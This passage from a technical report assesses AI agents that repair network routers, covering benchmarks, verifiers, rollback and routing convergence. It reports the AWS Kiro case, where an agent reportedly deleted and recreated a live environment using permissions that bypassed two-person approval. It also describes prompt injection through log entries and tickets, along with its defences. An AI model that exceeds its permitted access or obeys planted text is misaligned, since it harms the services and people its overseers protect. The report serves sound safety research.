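A wrong change matters more if it harms something outside the task, and the evidence on how often that happens is mixed. In *ANI-Gamut*, Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026) tested agents on an emulated network shared by many customers. One task was to add, move and remove some of a customer's sites. An agent typing raw commands failed all six attempts, completing about 85% of the required connections each time. An agent that filled in a structured request for other software to carry out succeeded all six times.

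No run in the study damaged another customer's service, even when the researchers made the network drop packets. Bracciale and colleagues mainly credit the network's design, which gave each customer a separate routing table, and the agents' tendency to abandon tasks they could not complete. However, the largest group had only 20 runs, and zero cases in 20 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. R1 also lacks the protection of separate routing tables, since everyone in the office depends on the same one.

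*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) tested automatic repair of simulated faults in shared cloud services. A language model that made repairs directly restored service in 64% of trials, but it degraded about 26% of the services that had been working before. Conventional software with fixed rules did only slightly better, restoring service in 66% of trials and degrading about 20% of working services. Some of the danger therefore comes from automating repairs, whether or not a language model chooses them.

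The most recent models still often fail at this kind of work. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) ran 3,000 trials in which agents had to repair realistic business applications without causing new harm. The best configuration passed 64% of the time. They also cite an experiment called R2Act, in which 40% to 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action. If routers are at all similar, an agent's diagnostic accuracy will overstate how well it repairs faults.

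### Misleading text in logs and tickets

An agent bases its diagnosis partly on text that other people wrote, and some of that text may be wrong or malicious. Prompt injection, in which somebody plants text that the model treats as an instruction, is a more serious problem than the honest mistakes in FaulT-Bench.

An agent can mistake text it is examining for instructions, because a language model receives both as one stream of text. Developers train models to tell the two apart, but this does not always work. An outsider may be able to add text to that stream without access to the network. For example, if a router logs failed logins, each entry may include whatever the outsider typed as a username. Tickets, device names and messages from a neighbouring network can also contain outside text.

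Planted text can do harm without containing a command. For example, a false note that engineers have already ruled out the cable could lead the agent to skip the one check that would have found the fault.

The first defence is to check every ticket or log message against measurements that its author cannot alter. FaulT-Bench suggests that agents already do this fairly well when a real fault exists, although it did not test deliberate attacks. If a ticket is vague, operators can also ask for an address, a device and a time before an agent starts work on it.

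A stronger defence is to keep free text away from the model that proposes changes. Conventional software can extract a few fixed fields, such as the interface and the error code, and pass on only those. This removes most ways of planting instructions, but it also discards the unusual details in logs that a language model is good at interpreting. The permission rules described earlier are the last barrier, but planted text could still steer the agent towards a harmful action that the rules allow.

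Measurements can also mislead an agent, especially when they are out of date. In *WirelessOpsAgent*, Lu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) gave agents stale or inconsistent data about wireless networks. The safest existing design they tested had an unsafe-action rate of 82%. Their own agent, which rechecked the evidence before acting, reduced that to 10%. The researchers built these cases to cause trouble, so neither figure estimates how often agents act unsafely in ordinary work. The improvement is still large enough to justify taking a fresh reading before every change. At R1, that reading would show whether the session with A had already come back.

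### Outages after an agent's change

The best-known report of an AI agent causing an outage concerns Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. In December 2025, AWS's Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, failed for 13 hours in part of mainland China. The Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. According to The Verge's summary of that report, *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026), Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. The agent normally needed two people to approve a change, but it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than intended.

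Amazon rejected this account and blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave too much access. It said the same could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also stressed that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers had contacted it about the problem.

The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Amazon disputes that AI was the cause, but its statement does not address whether Kiro deleted the environment. Whether AI was the cause depends on what counts as a cause. Kiro could not have made the change alone without the excess permissions, but a person with the same permissions might well have hesitated before deleting a live environment. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which puts a second person back into the process.

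The case also shows that requiring two people to approve an agent's changes is not a reliable safeguard if the agent inherits an engineer's account that can bypass the requirement. The operator has to build the requirement into the agent's own permissions.

The Decoder quotes a senior AWS employee as saying that at least two outages occurred after engineers let an AI agent resolve an issue without intervention. The employee called them "small but entirely foreseeable". The second reportedly involved Amazon Q Developer, another Amazon AI tool. Amazon says the claim of a second AWS event is entirely false.

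In March 2026, Fortune (2026) described internal Amazon documents that had named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, somebody deleted that reference before the meeting to discuss the document. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that its cause was unrelated to AI.

None of these accounts describes an AI agent bringing down a carrier's network, and the Amazon outage affected Cost Explorer, a billing tool. The lack of such reports is weak evidence that agents are safe on carrier networks, because few operators yet let them change routing without approval. An operator whose agent did cause an outage might also publicly attribute it to a mistake in access settings, as Amazon did.

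## Whether independent checks and rollback contain a bad change

Agents sometimes propose wrong changes, so operators need ways to limit the damage. An independent check tests a proposed change with software that does not rely on the model's judgement. If a bad change still gets through, rollback may reverse it.

### How a verifier predicts the effect of a change

A network verifier computes where a network would send packets under a given configuration, then compares the result with requirements engineers have written. Batfish, mentioned earlier, is a well-known example. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, by Fogel, Fung and colleagues, describes how it works in four steps.

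Batfish first translates every router's configuration file into a common format, because each manufacturer has its own syntax. It then simulates the control plane, which also requires data on which links are up and which routes the neighbouring networks are announcing. It applies the routing rules repeatedly until no router's best routes change, which produces a forwarding table for each router.

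In the third step, Batfish tests the requirements. For a rule such as "guests cannot reach the payroll server", it looks for any packet that would break the rule. The current version starts with all the packets a guest could send and follows them through the network, keeping at each link only those that the forwarding tables and filters let through. If any packets reach the payroll server, the network breaks the rule. In the last step, Batfish shows the engineer an example packet, its path and the settings responsible. The analysis takes minutes even for networks with thousands of devices, according to Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool*.

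Suppose an agent proposes to delete R1's apparently unused route through provider B. With both providers up, Batfish finds nothing wrong. An engineer can also have it repeat the calculation with the link to A marked as failed, and this time every packet bound for the internet is lost. The rule that catches the mistake is

$$\text{accepted}_E(h, s) \Rightarrow \text{accepted}_{E'}(h, s)$$

for every packet header *h* and starting point *s*. *E* is the network in its normal state and *E′* is the same network after a failure it should survive. Any packet that gets through in *E* must also get through in *E′*.

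Fogel and colleagues checked the networks of two large universities against this rule and two similar ones. The operators knew of no faults in their networks, but the checks found many violations, and the operators confirmed that most were real configuration errors.

### Digital twins and staged rollouts

A digital twin is a copy of the network on which operators can try a change before making it on the real one. Wu, Zhou and colleagues describe it as an emulation tool for planning scenarios, managing changes and analysing their impact. Because it runs the manufacturers' own router software, an emulated network reproduces quirks that a verifier's simplified model may leave out. In *REAL*, Xia, Li and colleagues consider emulation impractical for large networks because of the computing power and memory it needs.

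An emulation also shows the result of only one run. If the result depends on which of two messages arrives first, another run may end differently. Engineers usually test an emulated network with sample packets, whereas a verifier can check every possible packet.

A staged rollout applies a change to a small part of the live network first, then continues if measurements stay normal. Bilal and colleagues include this step, with rollback triggers set in advance, in their example of an agent handling an incident. A staged rollout can reveal problems that nobody thought to model, but some users will experience them.

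The method works best when an operator plans to make the same change on hundreds of devices. The company has only one R1, but it could still move to provider B in stages, shifting traffic bound for a tenth of internet addresses first and the rest an hour later. An agent following the Smith and Pai draft could not do this alone, because the second step depends on the result of the first.

### The CORNETTO benchmark

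CORNETTO, a benchmark from researchers at ETH Zurich, uses Batfish to measure how well language models repair faulty configurations and how often the repairs break something else (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*).

Operators keep their configurations confidential, so the researchers generated configurations for networks of 20 to 754 routers with real network layouts. They inserted faults from a catalogue of 27 types, such as a wrong network number for a BGP neighbour or a missing entry in a filter. They used each type alone and made 50 combinations of two to eight faults. They placed each of these 77 sets in a small, a medium and a large network, which gave 231 scenarios. On average the faults changed less than 1% of the configuration lines, but in the worst case they broke half of the network's requirements.

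The requirements come in four kinds. Traffic from a given router must reach a destination, must not reach it, must pass through a particular router on the way, or must spread over a set number of paths. The researchers ran Batfish on the correct network and took everything that held there as a requirement.

After a model has edited the configuration, the software recomputes the forwarding and counts three groups of requirements. Let *f* be the number that the fault broke and the repair restored, and *u* the number that are still broken. Let *r* be the number of regressions, which are requirements that held before the repair and that the repair broke. The two scores are

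$$\text{Fix score} = \frac{f}{f + u + r} \qquad \text{Regression rate} = \frac{r}{f + u + r}$$

For example, suppose a bad filter in the company's network breaks ten requirements. An agent loosens the filter, which restores eight of them. But guests on the office Wi-Fi can now reach the payroll server and the personnel records, which breaks two requirements that held before. The fix score is 8/12, or 67%, and the regression rate is 2/12, or 17%. Without the regressions, the fix score would have been 8/10, or 80%.

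An agent that changes nothing gets zero on both scores, so it looks useless but perfectly safe. The scores also weight every requirement equally, so exposing the payroll server counts the same as cutting off a printer. Even a low regression rate can mean many newly broken requirements. The average scenario started with about 1,500 broken requirements, and in a scenario of that size a rate of 1.3% would mean about 20 new ones.

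Protogeros and colleagues gave nine models the network layout, the configuration files and the list of broken requirements, and asked for a repair in a single pass. GPT-5.2 had the highest fix score, 57.8%, and a regression rate, which measures new damage, of 8.6%. It restored everything without breaking anything in only 25.5% of scenarios. Claude 4.5 Opus had a lower fix score, 44.2%, but its regression rate was 3.5% and it made perfect repairs in almost as many scenarios, 24.3%. An operator choosing by fix score alone would pick GPT-5.2, even though its regression rate was more than twice as high.

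Most of the models did better when given the whole network's configuration than when given only the faulty files. In designs that confine each agent to one device, as the Smith and Pai draft does by default, an agent may therefore lack information from healthy routers that would help it find the right repair.

### What access to a verifier changed

In a follow-up, *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) tested models as agents on the same 231 scenarios. Each agent had up to 30 steps, in which it could read files as needed, edit a working copy, undo its edits and try again. The researchers tested two of the models with and without a tool that ran the verifier and reported what was fixed, still broken or newly broken.

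| Model | Set-up | Fix score | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | No verifier | 45.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | Verifier | 40.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | Verifier, all files supplied at the start | 49.1% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No verifier | 18.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Verifier | 20.0% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Verifier, all files supplied at the start | 14.8% | 8.3% |

With the verifier, GPT-5 mini caused 70% less new damage but also repaired about a tenth less. Asadli and colleagues suggest that the extra checking made it more cautious. The loss seems avoidable, because the same model repaired more than in any other setup when it had both the verifier and all the files from the start. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, performed poorly with so much text at once, and its regression rate ended up higher than without the verifier.

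Some of these differences may be due to chance. GPT-5 mini scored slightly better with a limit of 20 steps than with 30, which the researchers attribute partly to randomness in its answers. The fall in regressions is more convincing because it occurred with both models when they fetched files as needed.

The agents could ignore the verifier. They used it two or three times per task on average, and if an agent ran out of steps, the system submitted its work as it stood. An operator could instead require the check and reject any change that causes a regression. In this experiment, that rule would have blocked every regression the researchers counted, because they used the same software for the verifier and for scoring. It would also have rejected some repairs that did far more good than harm, leaving those for an engineer.

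Using the same software to verify changes and score the results also favors the verifier, because the scores would not reveal errors in its simulation. The verifier had a complete list of requirements from a correct copy of the network as well. The study therefore cannot show how much damage a verifier would miss on a real network. The study also used only files, so undoing an edit meant restoring text, with no live traffic to disrupt.

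Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably repair more. The absolute scores are therefore a poor guide to current agents, and they don't show how much a verifier would help a model that makes fewer mistakes.

### What a verifier can miss

A verifier checks only the requirements it is given. If nobody has written down that R1 must survive the loss of provider A, a change that deletes the route through B will pass. Operators rarely have a complete list of requirements. They could derive one from the previous configuration, as the ETH researchers did from a correct configuration, but then any mistake already in the network becomes a requirement, and the verifier flags intended changes as violations.

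Written requirements can also be ambiguous. Brown and colleagues point out that "set A of hosts should reach set B" could require every host in A to reach every host in B, or only some host in A to reach some host in B. They also found that a thorough search turns up many violations engineers do not care about, such as the loss of packets with forged addresses, which can make the serious ones hard to find.

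A verifier that computes only the paths packets take can't detect other reasons to reject a change. It would approve moving all the traffic to provider B even if the link were too small to carry it, or if B charged extra above a certain volume.

The verifier's model of the network may also be wrong. Batfish calculates what routers should do with their configurations, so it cannot catch a bug in a router's software. Even without such bugs, manufacturers leave some behaviour undocumented. Brown and colleagues give the example of a BGP neighbour whose configuration refers to a filter that does not exist. An agent could cause this by mistyping one name. The verifier's developers would have had to find out by experiment whether the router then accepts or rejects that neighbour's routes.

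Birkner, Brodmann and colleagues (2021), in *Metha*, used automated tests to find bugs in the network models of all three verification tools they examined, including Batfish. Batfish's developers now compare its results every day with data from emulated and live networks. They say that this has greatly reduced the errors but doesn't guarantee that the model matches reality, and that even an imperfect model finds serious mistakes. After interviewing network engineers, Ye, Tafoya and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification*, blame hand-built models for the limited use of verifiers and recommend emulation instead.

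Finally, this kind of verifier examines the state the network settles into, and some networks can settle into more than one. Brown and colleagues describe a common design with two border routers, each of which prefers routes learned from the other. The final paths depend on which router hears about a destination first. Batfish always calculates the same final state so that engineers get consistent results, but the real network may settle into the other. Asadli and colleagues acknowledge that static analysis also misses temporary faults on the way to the final state. The agent in the earlier example, which deletes R1's session with A and then re-enters it, would therefore pass the check.

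### Saving, checking and restoring

Smith and Pai rely mainly on checks made after a change. Their guardrail layer compares each proposal with the permission rules described earlier, but they do not require a verifier to predict how the change would affect traffic.

Before changing anything, the agent must record the current state in enough detail to restore it. For a configuration change, this means saving the relevant section of the configuration. If the agent can't save the state, it must call a person instead of making the change.

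After acting, the agent must run its fault detection again on new measurements from the device, not stored readings. It must also switch off the timer that normally stops it from raising the same alarm twice within five minutes. With the timer on, a failed repair would look like a success because the alarm would stay silent even if the fault remained.

If the problem has not improved, or the check finds a new one at warning level or above, the agent must restore the saved state and call a person. Smith and Pai chose the warning level, which is below the most serious one, so that the agent reacts before damage builds up. However, a minor, unrelated warning could make the agent reverse a good repair. At R1, that would move all the traffic a second time unnecessarily.

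The draft's requirements leave open how long an agent should wait before checking a change and how widely it should check. After a restart, a BGP session needs time to reopen and receive its routes, so an agent that checks after two seconds will record a failure. The draft requires new measurements only from the resource the agent changed. Suppose the interface to A is corrupting packets and the agent switches it off. The errors on that interface stop because it no longer carries traffic, but the link to B may be overloaded. The agent will not find out unless the operator has told it to check B as well.

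The rule limiting each action to one target makes rollback simpler, since there is only one thing to restore and one likely cause if something gets worse. The ban on multi-step repairs also makes rollback simpler. If an agent moves traffic, changes a link and then stops before moving the traffic back, restoring the link's old settings does not return the traffic to where it was.

Together these two rules exclude most of the repairs in CORNETTO, where the faults in a scenario affected between five and six routers on average. The ETH results therefore apply to agents with more freedom to act than Smith and Pai would allow.

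### What rollback can restore at R1

Rollback works well for a setting that has an old value, but some actions change no setting at all.

| Action on R1 | What the agent can save | What rollback does |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the preference for A | The old preference | Restores it; traffic moves back to A |
| Change an OSPF cost | The old cost | Restores it; routers compute their paths again |
| Switch off the interface to A | The interface's setting | Switches it on; the session and its routes return later |
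| Restart the session with B | The session's status and routes | Nothing, because the configuration never changed |
| Clear an error counter | The old count | Nothing; the count survives only in the agent's records |

Restarting the session with B discards the routes that R1 has learned from B. Even if the agent saved a list of them, it can't load the list back into R1, because those routes are valid only while B is announcing them. R1 has to wait for the session to reopen. If the session stays closed, the agent has no earlier configuration to restore, and someone has to telephone B.

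Smith and Pai call a session restart "recoverable", and the session does usually come back by itself. They do not say whether the action registry should list a restart as reversible. An operator should classify it as irreversible. The agent may then restart a session only in response to an alarm of the highest severity, and less often than it may take reversible actions.

Even so, the draft is hard to apply literally to restarts. It requires the agent, before any action, to save enough data to restore the earlier condition, and no saved data can do that after a restart. Read strictly, this rule would forbid restarts, which the same draft lists as suitable for an agent to perform alone.

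Rollback works best for the first two changes in the table. The draft prohibits one of them and sends the other to an engineer, but lets the agent restart sessions by default. One reason to restrict the first two changes is that a wrong preference or cost can misdirect traffic far beyond R1 before anyone reverses it. But an operator should not assume that an agent can undo the actions it is allowed to take alone.

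Restoring a configuration also does not undo what happened while the bad change was in place. If R1 was cut off for three minutes, the rollback does not reconnect the video calls that dropped.

### Facebook's outage of October 2021

Facebook lost both its check and its means of repair in one incident. The case shows how safeguards can fail, but it doesn't show how AI agents behave because none was involved.

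On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, a command meant to assess the spare capacity of Facebook's backbone disconnected the whole backbone, cutting off the company's data centres worldwide. Facebook (2021) said the next day that it had a tool to audit such commands and stop dangerous ones, but a bug prevented the tool from stopping this one. According to Communications of the ACM, the company has not disclosed the command or the bug, so outsiders cannot judge how easy the failure would have been to prevent.

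A second automatic safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names like facebook.com into addresses, withdraw their own BGP announcements when they cannot reach the data centres. This makes sense when one location has a bad connection, because users can reach another. But when the backbone went down, every location withdrew its announcements at once, so nobody on the internet could reach the DNS servers even though they were still running.

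Engineers could not reverse the command remotely because their normal access ran over the networks that were down, and their out-of-band access, a separate route for emergencies, was down too. Many of their internal repair tools also needed DNS. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where security measures against intruders slowed them down. Once the backbone was back, engineers restored services gradually, because a sudden return of traffic could have overloaded electrical systems and caused new crashes. Facebook credits earlier drills for how smoothly the restoration of services went.

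In their draft, Smith and Pai partly address this problem by recommending that a check block the action if the check itself runs into an error. That helps if the checking software crashes, but not if it runs normally and gives the wrong answer. The redundancy they want for forbidden actions would also be useful for other changes. A verifier and a digital twin from different developers would be a reasonable pair, as long as they do not rely on the same mistaken data about the network.

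Rollback has to start on the device itself to work after access is lost. NETCONF has an optional feature for this called confirmed commit. The router applies a new configuration provisionally and returns to the old one unless it receives a confirmation within a set time, ten minutes by default. If a change cuts R1 off, the confirmation never arrives and R1 restores its old configuration. The draft does not require this feature, and the feature would not help after a session restart, because a restart involves no new configuration.

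An agent installed on R1 could also start the rollback locally, but the draft's rules may prevent this. Suppose the agent switches off the interface to A while B is down. R1 loses its connection to the AI model, which puts the agent at degradation level 1, where the draft disables "all autonomous actions". Taken literally, this would stop the agent from switching the interface back on. Smith and Pai probably did not intend this, since restoring a saved setting requires no advice from a model. An operator who adopts their rules should add an explicit exception for rollback and give engineers a way into R1 that uses neither provider, such as a mobile modem on its management port.

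## Acting while routing is still converging

During convergence, routers are still exchanging updates and some packets are lost. An agent that changes a router during this period may be responding to a fault that is already clearing on its own, and the change can delay recovery. Verifiers and rollback don't cover this period, because a verifier predicts the state the network will settle into and rollback restores an earlier one.

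### What happens after a session fails

When R1's session with provider A fails, the company's outgoing and incoming traffic recover separately.

Outgoing traffic depends mostly on R1. R1 detects the failure at once if the link goes dead, or later if A's regular messages stop arriving. It then discards every route it learned from A, picks the next-best route for each block of addresses and writes the results into its forwarding table. R1 already has B's routes, so it needs nothing from other routers. But if R1 holds every internet route, it has about a million entries to rewrite, and it keeps sending packets for a given block towards A until it rewrites that block's entry.

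Incoming traffic depends on routers that the company does not run. A can no longer reach the company directly, so it sends its neighbours a withdrawal, a message that cancels its earlier announcement. Suppose two of those neighbours, networks C and D, are also linked to each other. Both normally send traffic for the company straight to A. Each also has a spare route through the other and a longer one through B.

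1. The withdrawal reaches C and D, and each deletes its direct route through A.
2. C switches to its spare route through D, because it is shorter than the route through B. D switches to its spare route through C.
3. Packets for the company now travel from C to D and back again. This is a routing loop. Each packet carries a counter that falls by one at every router, and the router that brings it to zero discards the packet.
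4. C announces its new path to D. The path lists D itself, so D rejects it. D's announcement has the same effect at C.
5. Both switch to the route through B, and the loop ends.

The spare routes were useless from the start because both led through A. But C cannot simply delete every route that mentions A. *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) explains that A may have withdrawn only its direct route to C as a matter of policy, and the indirect route may still work.

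Trying dead routes in this way is called path exploration, and it grows quickly with the number of networks. In *Delayed Internet Routing Convergence* (2001), Labovitz, Ahuja and colleagues describe an example where three networks need 48 processing steps to establish that a destination is no longer reachable. The worst case grows factorially in theory, though they thought it unlikely to occur in practice.

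A timer can slow each step. After a BGP router announces a route to a neighbour, it normally waits, by default for 30 seconds, before announcing a change to that route. The wait reduces the number of messages because the router can skip intermediate changes. But if C has just made an announcement, step 4 may have to wait for the timer, which prolongs the loop.

OSPF routers inside one organisation also go through an inconsistent period, usually a much shorter one. After a link fails, each router recomputes its paths from the updated map. If one finishes before its neighbour, the two may send packets back and forth until the neighbour finishes too.

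### How long convergence takes

Labovitz and colleagues made the best-known measurements of routing convergence around the end of the 1990s. Over two years they injected more than 250,000 artificial route changes into the internet, using only addresses assigned to their own research, and recorded the updates that more than 25 providers sent. Switching to a backup path took three minutes on average and up to 15 minutes in some cases.

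Routing settled within 90 seconds in 70% of cases when a route appeared or became shorter, but in only 5% when a route disappeared or became longer. Routers can adopt a better route immediately, but after losing one they first have to explore the alternatives. An agent that switches off R1's preferred link therefore starts the slow kind of change, even if switching the link back on later is faster.

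The researchers also sent packets to 100 websites every second. Packet loss was normally below 1%, but it peaked at 17% after one kind of switch between paths and 32% after the other, then declined over about three minutes.

These figures are out of date because the internet and its routers have changed a lot. More recently, for *The Effects of iBGP Convergence* (2025), Schmid, Schneider and colleagues built a laboratory network of 11 real routers, withdrew routes at one exit and measured how long packets failed to get out through the other.

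| Blocks of addresses withdrawn | Median time without a working path |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45 milliseconds |
| 10,000 | 1.3 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 216 seconds |

Labovitz and colleagues timed how long routing tables kept changing across many providers, while Schmid and colleagues timed packet loss inside one network. The newer figures therefore do not show that the internet as a whole now converges in seconds.

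A smaller example from Schmid and colleagues explains why the number of blocks matters so much. Three routers stand in a row, with 10 milliseconds of travel time on each link. The first and the third each have a way out, and everyone uses the first until the neighbouring network there withdraws its route. Let *x* be the time in milliseconds that a router takes to process a message. For packets sent from the middle router, the time without a working path is

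$$20 + (10 + 20 + 10) + 3x = 60 + 3x$$

The first 20 milliseconds fall before the withdrawal, because packets already in transit arrive too late to get out. The withdrawal then takes 10 milliseconds to reach the first router, the news takes another 20 milliseconds to reach the third, and the third router's announcement takes 10 milliseconds to reach the middle one. Each of the three routers also adds a processing time, *x*. For one block of addresses, *x* is small. For a million, messages queue at every router, and processing accounts for nearly all of the delay.

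It is hard to predict what will shorten the convergence period. Schmid and colleagues found that announcing a backup route at all times roughly halved the duration of packet loss after a route was withdrawn. But when the original route became longer instead of being withdrawn, the same precaution raised the median duration from zero to 169 milliseconds, probably because one router switched early and then dropped packets arriving from an unexpected direction.

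Large events matter most for an agent because convergence after a whole session fails may last from seconds to minutes, roughly as long as the agent needs to collect data, consult a model and act. The network will usually have recovered from the failure of a single route before any software takes a reading.

### Why an agent's timing goes wrong

During convergence, an agent measures a network state that will soon change. While C and D are sending packets in a loop, each has what looks like a valid route to the company. An agent at C might conclude that D is broken. An agent at R1 might find both links working but very little traffic arriving, and blame B.

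Taking readings more often helps only partly. Schmid and colleagues avoided querying their routers during convergence because the extra load would have changed the behaviour they wanted to measure. They monitored copies of the network's traffic instead, but few agents have such a complete view.

The answer can also come too late. *SoK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 139 groups of papers on software that interprets requests or network data and makes decisions about networks, often using a language model. Fifty claimed their software was fast enough for its control loop or time limit, but only four supported this with measurements that matched the claim. In one of the review's own tests, every request met a ten-second limit when requests came one at a time, but none did when about five arrived each second and had to queue. A widespread outage is likely to cause such a queue, because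 many agents would consult the same model at once.

For an action to suit the state that prompted it, the whole sequence has to finish before that state changes:

$$t_{\text{read}} + t_{\text{queue}} + t_{\text{model}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{state}}$$

A faster model reduces only one of the four terms on the left.

The agent's own action may then start another round of convergence. Restarting R1's session with A, or switching off the interface, makes A withdraw its routes to the company's addresses, and other networks have to explore paths again. Lowering R1's preference for A causes less disturbance, because it moves only outgoing traffic and R1 does not pass A's routes on to anyone. Smith and Pai rate session restarts as less risky than changes to routing settings, but during convergence a restart can cause more disturbance than a change like this one.

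Even reapplying a correct configuration can disturb routing. Twabi and colleagues describe an agent that sets up OSPF by disabling its messages on all interfaces and then enabling them on the one it needs. This works on a new router. If the agent later repeats the commands to make sure they are in place, the working interface briefly stops sending messages. The neighbouring router may miss an expected message and drop the connection, and both routers then have to recompute their paths.

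An agent may also act again before it has seen the result of its first action. In the NetConfArena configuration tests, Liu and colleagues found that some agents issued several actions in one turn and assumed results they had never received. On a network that is still converging, such an agent would make its second change while guessing what the first had done.

These arguments are based on how routing works, not on incidents with agents. Bilal and colleagues list outdated evidence among the new kinds of failure that language-model tools bring to operations, but few experiments have tested for it in routing. Zhou and colleagues, for example, tested routing repairs on one simulated router with several switches, so no routers had to agree on new paths and an agent could not fail by acting too early. No one knows how often agents make this mistake on real networks.

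### A timeline for R1

The times below are invented. The agent in this example has no rule about convergence and is allowed to repair a failed session only by restarting it.

| Time | R1 and the internet | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Session with A fails; R1 starts moving outgoing traffic to B | – |
| 5 s | Outgoing traffic works again; other networks are still exploring paths to the company | Reads "session down" and a burst of route changes, and consults the model |
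| 60 s | Session with A returns by itself; A's routes start to arrive | Still waiting for an answer |
| 75 s | R1 has about half of A's routes | Receives the advice to restart the session, and does so |
| 76 s | R1 discards A's routes again; A withdraws the company's addresses again | – |
| 105 s | Session reopens; A's routes start to arrive from the beginning | – |
| 110 s | Most of A's routes are still missing | Checks the result and finds that the repair has failed |

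The advice was reasonable for the network's state at 5 seconds but wrong for its state at 75 seconds. With the agent, the last disturbance came at 105 seconds, after a second withdrawal, rather than at 60 seconds.

One such mistake does limited harm because B is carrying the outgoing traffic. But the restart itself causes the missing routes found by the check at 110 seconds, and an agent that responds with another restart could keep A out of use indefinitely.

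The agent could have avoided the restart by comparing the record that Smith and Pai require before each action with the alarm that started the process. The record would have shown a working session at 75 seconds, but Smith and Pai do not require this comparison. An operator could easily add a rule that cancels the action if the fault has gone.

### Flap damping, a stabiliser that could prolong outages

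Automation without AI has delayed convergence before. In the 1990s, links that kept failing and recovering flooded the internet with BGP updates. Engineers responded with route flap damping, which makes a router temporarily ignore an unstable route. *BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, 1998) states that one goal was to avoid slowing convergence for routes that were usually stable.

A router with damping keeps a penalty score for each route from each neighbour. On Cisco routers, a withdrawal adds 1,000 points by default and a changed path adds 500. The score halves every 15 minutes, so after *t* minutes a score of $p_0$ has fallen to

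$$p(t) = p_0 \times 2^{-t/15}$$

The router ignores the route once the score passes 2,000 and uses it again when the score falls below 750, or after an hour at most.

Mao and colleagues showed how route flap damping can suppress a route that fails only once. In their example, five networks are all linked to one another, and a sixth is linked only to the fifth. The first network withdraws a route once and later announces it again. Meanwhile, the fifth network tries dead paths and announces each one to the sixth. The sixth receives three changed paths and a withdrawal, which add up to 2,500 penalty points. By the damping formula, it will then ignore the route for about 26 minutes, even though the route has recovered. With the settings operators recommended at the time, the suppression could last up to an hour.

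One failure can produce many updates, and more in a well-connected network, but the designers had treated the number of updates as a measure of how unstable a link was. RIPE's *Route Flap Damping*, a 2002 post to a mailing list for network operators, describes severe cases of the problem seen in practice that July.

Many operators switched damping off. Twelve years after Mao and colleagues' paper, the standard *Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (RFC 7196; Pelsser, Bush and colleagues, 2014) proposed keeping damping but raising the threshold. It draws on a week of measurements at a busy router.

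| Threshold | Share of routes the router would ignore | Reduction in updates |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 13.2% | 47% |
| 6,000 | 1.3% | 19% |
| 12,000 | 0.2% | 11% |

Just 3% of the address blocks accounted for 36% of the messages, so a high threshold still suppresses the routes that cause the most messages and spares most of the others. Pelsser and colleagues recommended a threshold of at least 6,000, or 12,000 for cautious operators. They asked manufacturers to keep the old defaults to avoid disrupting existing networks, so an operator who turns damping on without adjusting it may still get the threshold of 2,000.

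An agent could trigger damping with its own repairs. Suppose it restarts R1's session with A three times, two minutes apart, and a router elsewhere counts each restart as a withdrawal. Under Cisco's defaults the score reaches about 2,740, and that router ignores the company's route through A for 28 minutes. Smith and Pai's default limit of three actions a day on one target would allow all three restarts if the agent's developer had listed restarts as reversible in the action registry.

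Pelsser and colleagues also suggested a test mode in which a router calculates penalties but does not ignore any routes. Operators could test an agent's convergence rule in the same way by running the agent in dry-run mode, logging when the rule would have stopped it from acting, and comparing those times with the periods when routes were actually changing.

### Putting changes in a safe order

Some planned changes are safe only if the commands run in a particular order. In an example from *Snowcap* (Schneider, Birkner and Vanbever, 2021), an operator uses three commands to add a BGP session and change two link costs, and wants to keep certain traffic behind a firewall. Only two of the six possible orders keep that traffic behind the firewall throughout and avoid unnecessary traffic shifts. If the operator adds the session first, traffic bypasses the firewall until another command takes effect.

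Established good practice reduces the risk of disruption but does not remove it. A common reorganisation of how routers share BGP routes was simulated on 80 real network layouts. Applying the commands in random order caused loops or lost traffic in 73% of the networks in at least some runs. The recommended method, adding all the new sessions before removing the old ones, reduced this to 25%. But in more than a tenth of the networks, over 85% of the orders that followed the recommendation still caused these problems. *Survey of Consistent Software-Defined Network Updates* (2016) also found that industry rules of thumb do not guarantee a change without losses. It adds that a lost or badly delayed command can leave a network inconsistent and hard to troubleshoot. An agent that stops halfway through a change poses the same risk.

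Snowcap uses a simulator to search for a safe order in which to apply commands. When an order fails, it identifies the commands responsible, adds a constraint such as "*d* before *c*", and searches again. The search usually takes no more than a few seconds. Snowcap then applies the commands to the live network one at a time, waiting for convergence after each. This keeps every converged state safe, but it cannot always prevent brief loops or losses while the routers are converging.

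A later system from the same group, Chameleon, controls the convergence itself. In the Internet Society's *Taming the Transient While Reconfiguring BGP*, Tibor Schneider gives an example in which five routers have to move their traffic from an exit on the left to one on the right. At first, only the rightmost router has a route through the new exit. Chameleon makes that router prefer the new exit, so that it announces the route to the others. Chameleon then switches the others one by one, from right to left, so that each sends its traffic to a router that has already moved. It sends each command only after the network meets a condition set for that command. According to Schneider, Chameleon can complete large changes within minutes without losing packets.

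Brief losses are worth avoiding partly because they can spread. Schneider points out that a router with no route for a few milliseconds may send a withdrawal to neighbouring networks and then announce the route again, which starts convergence there too.

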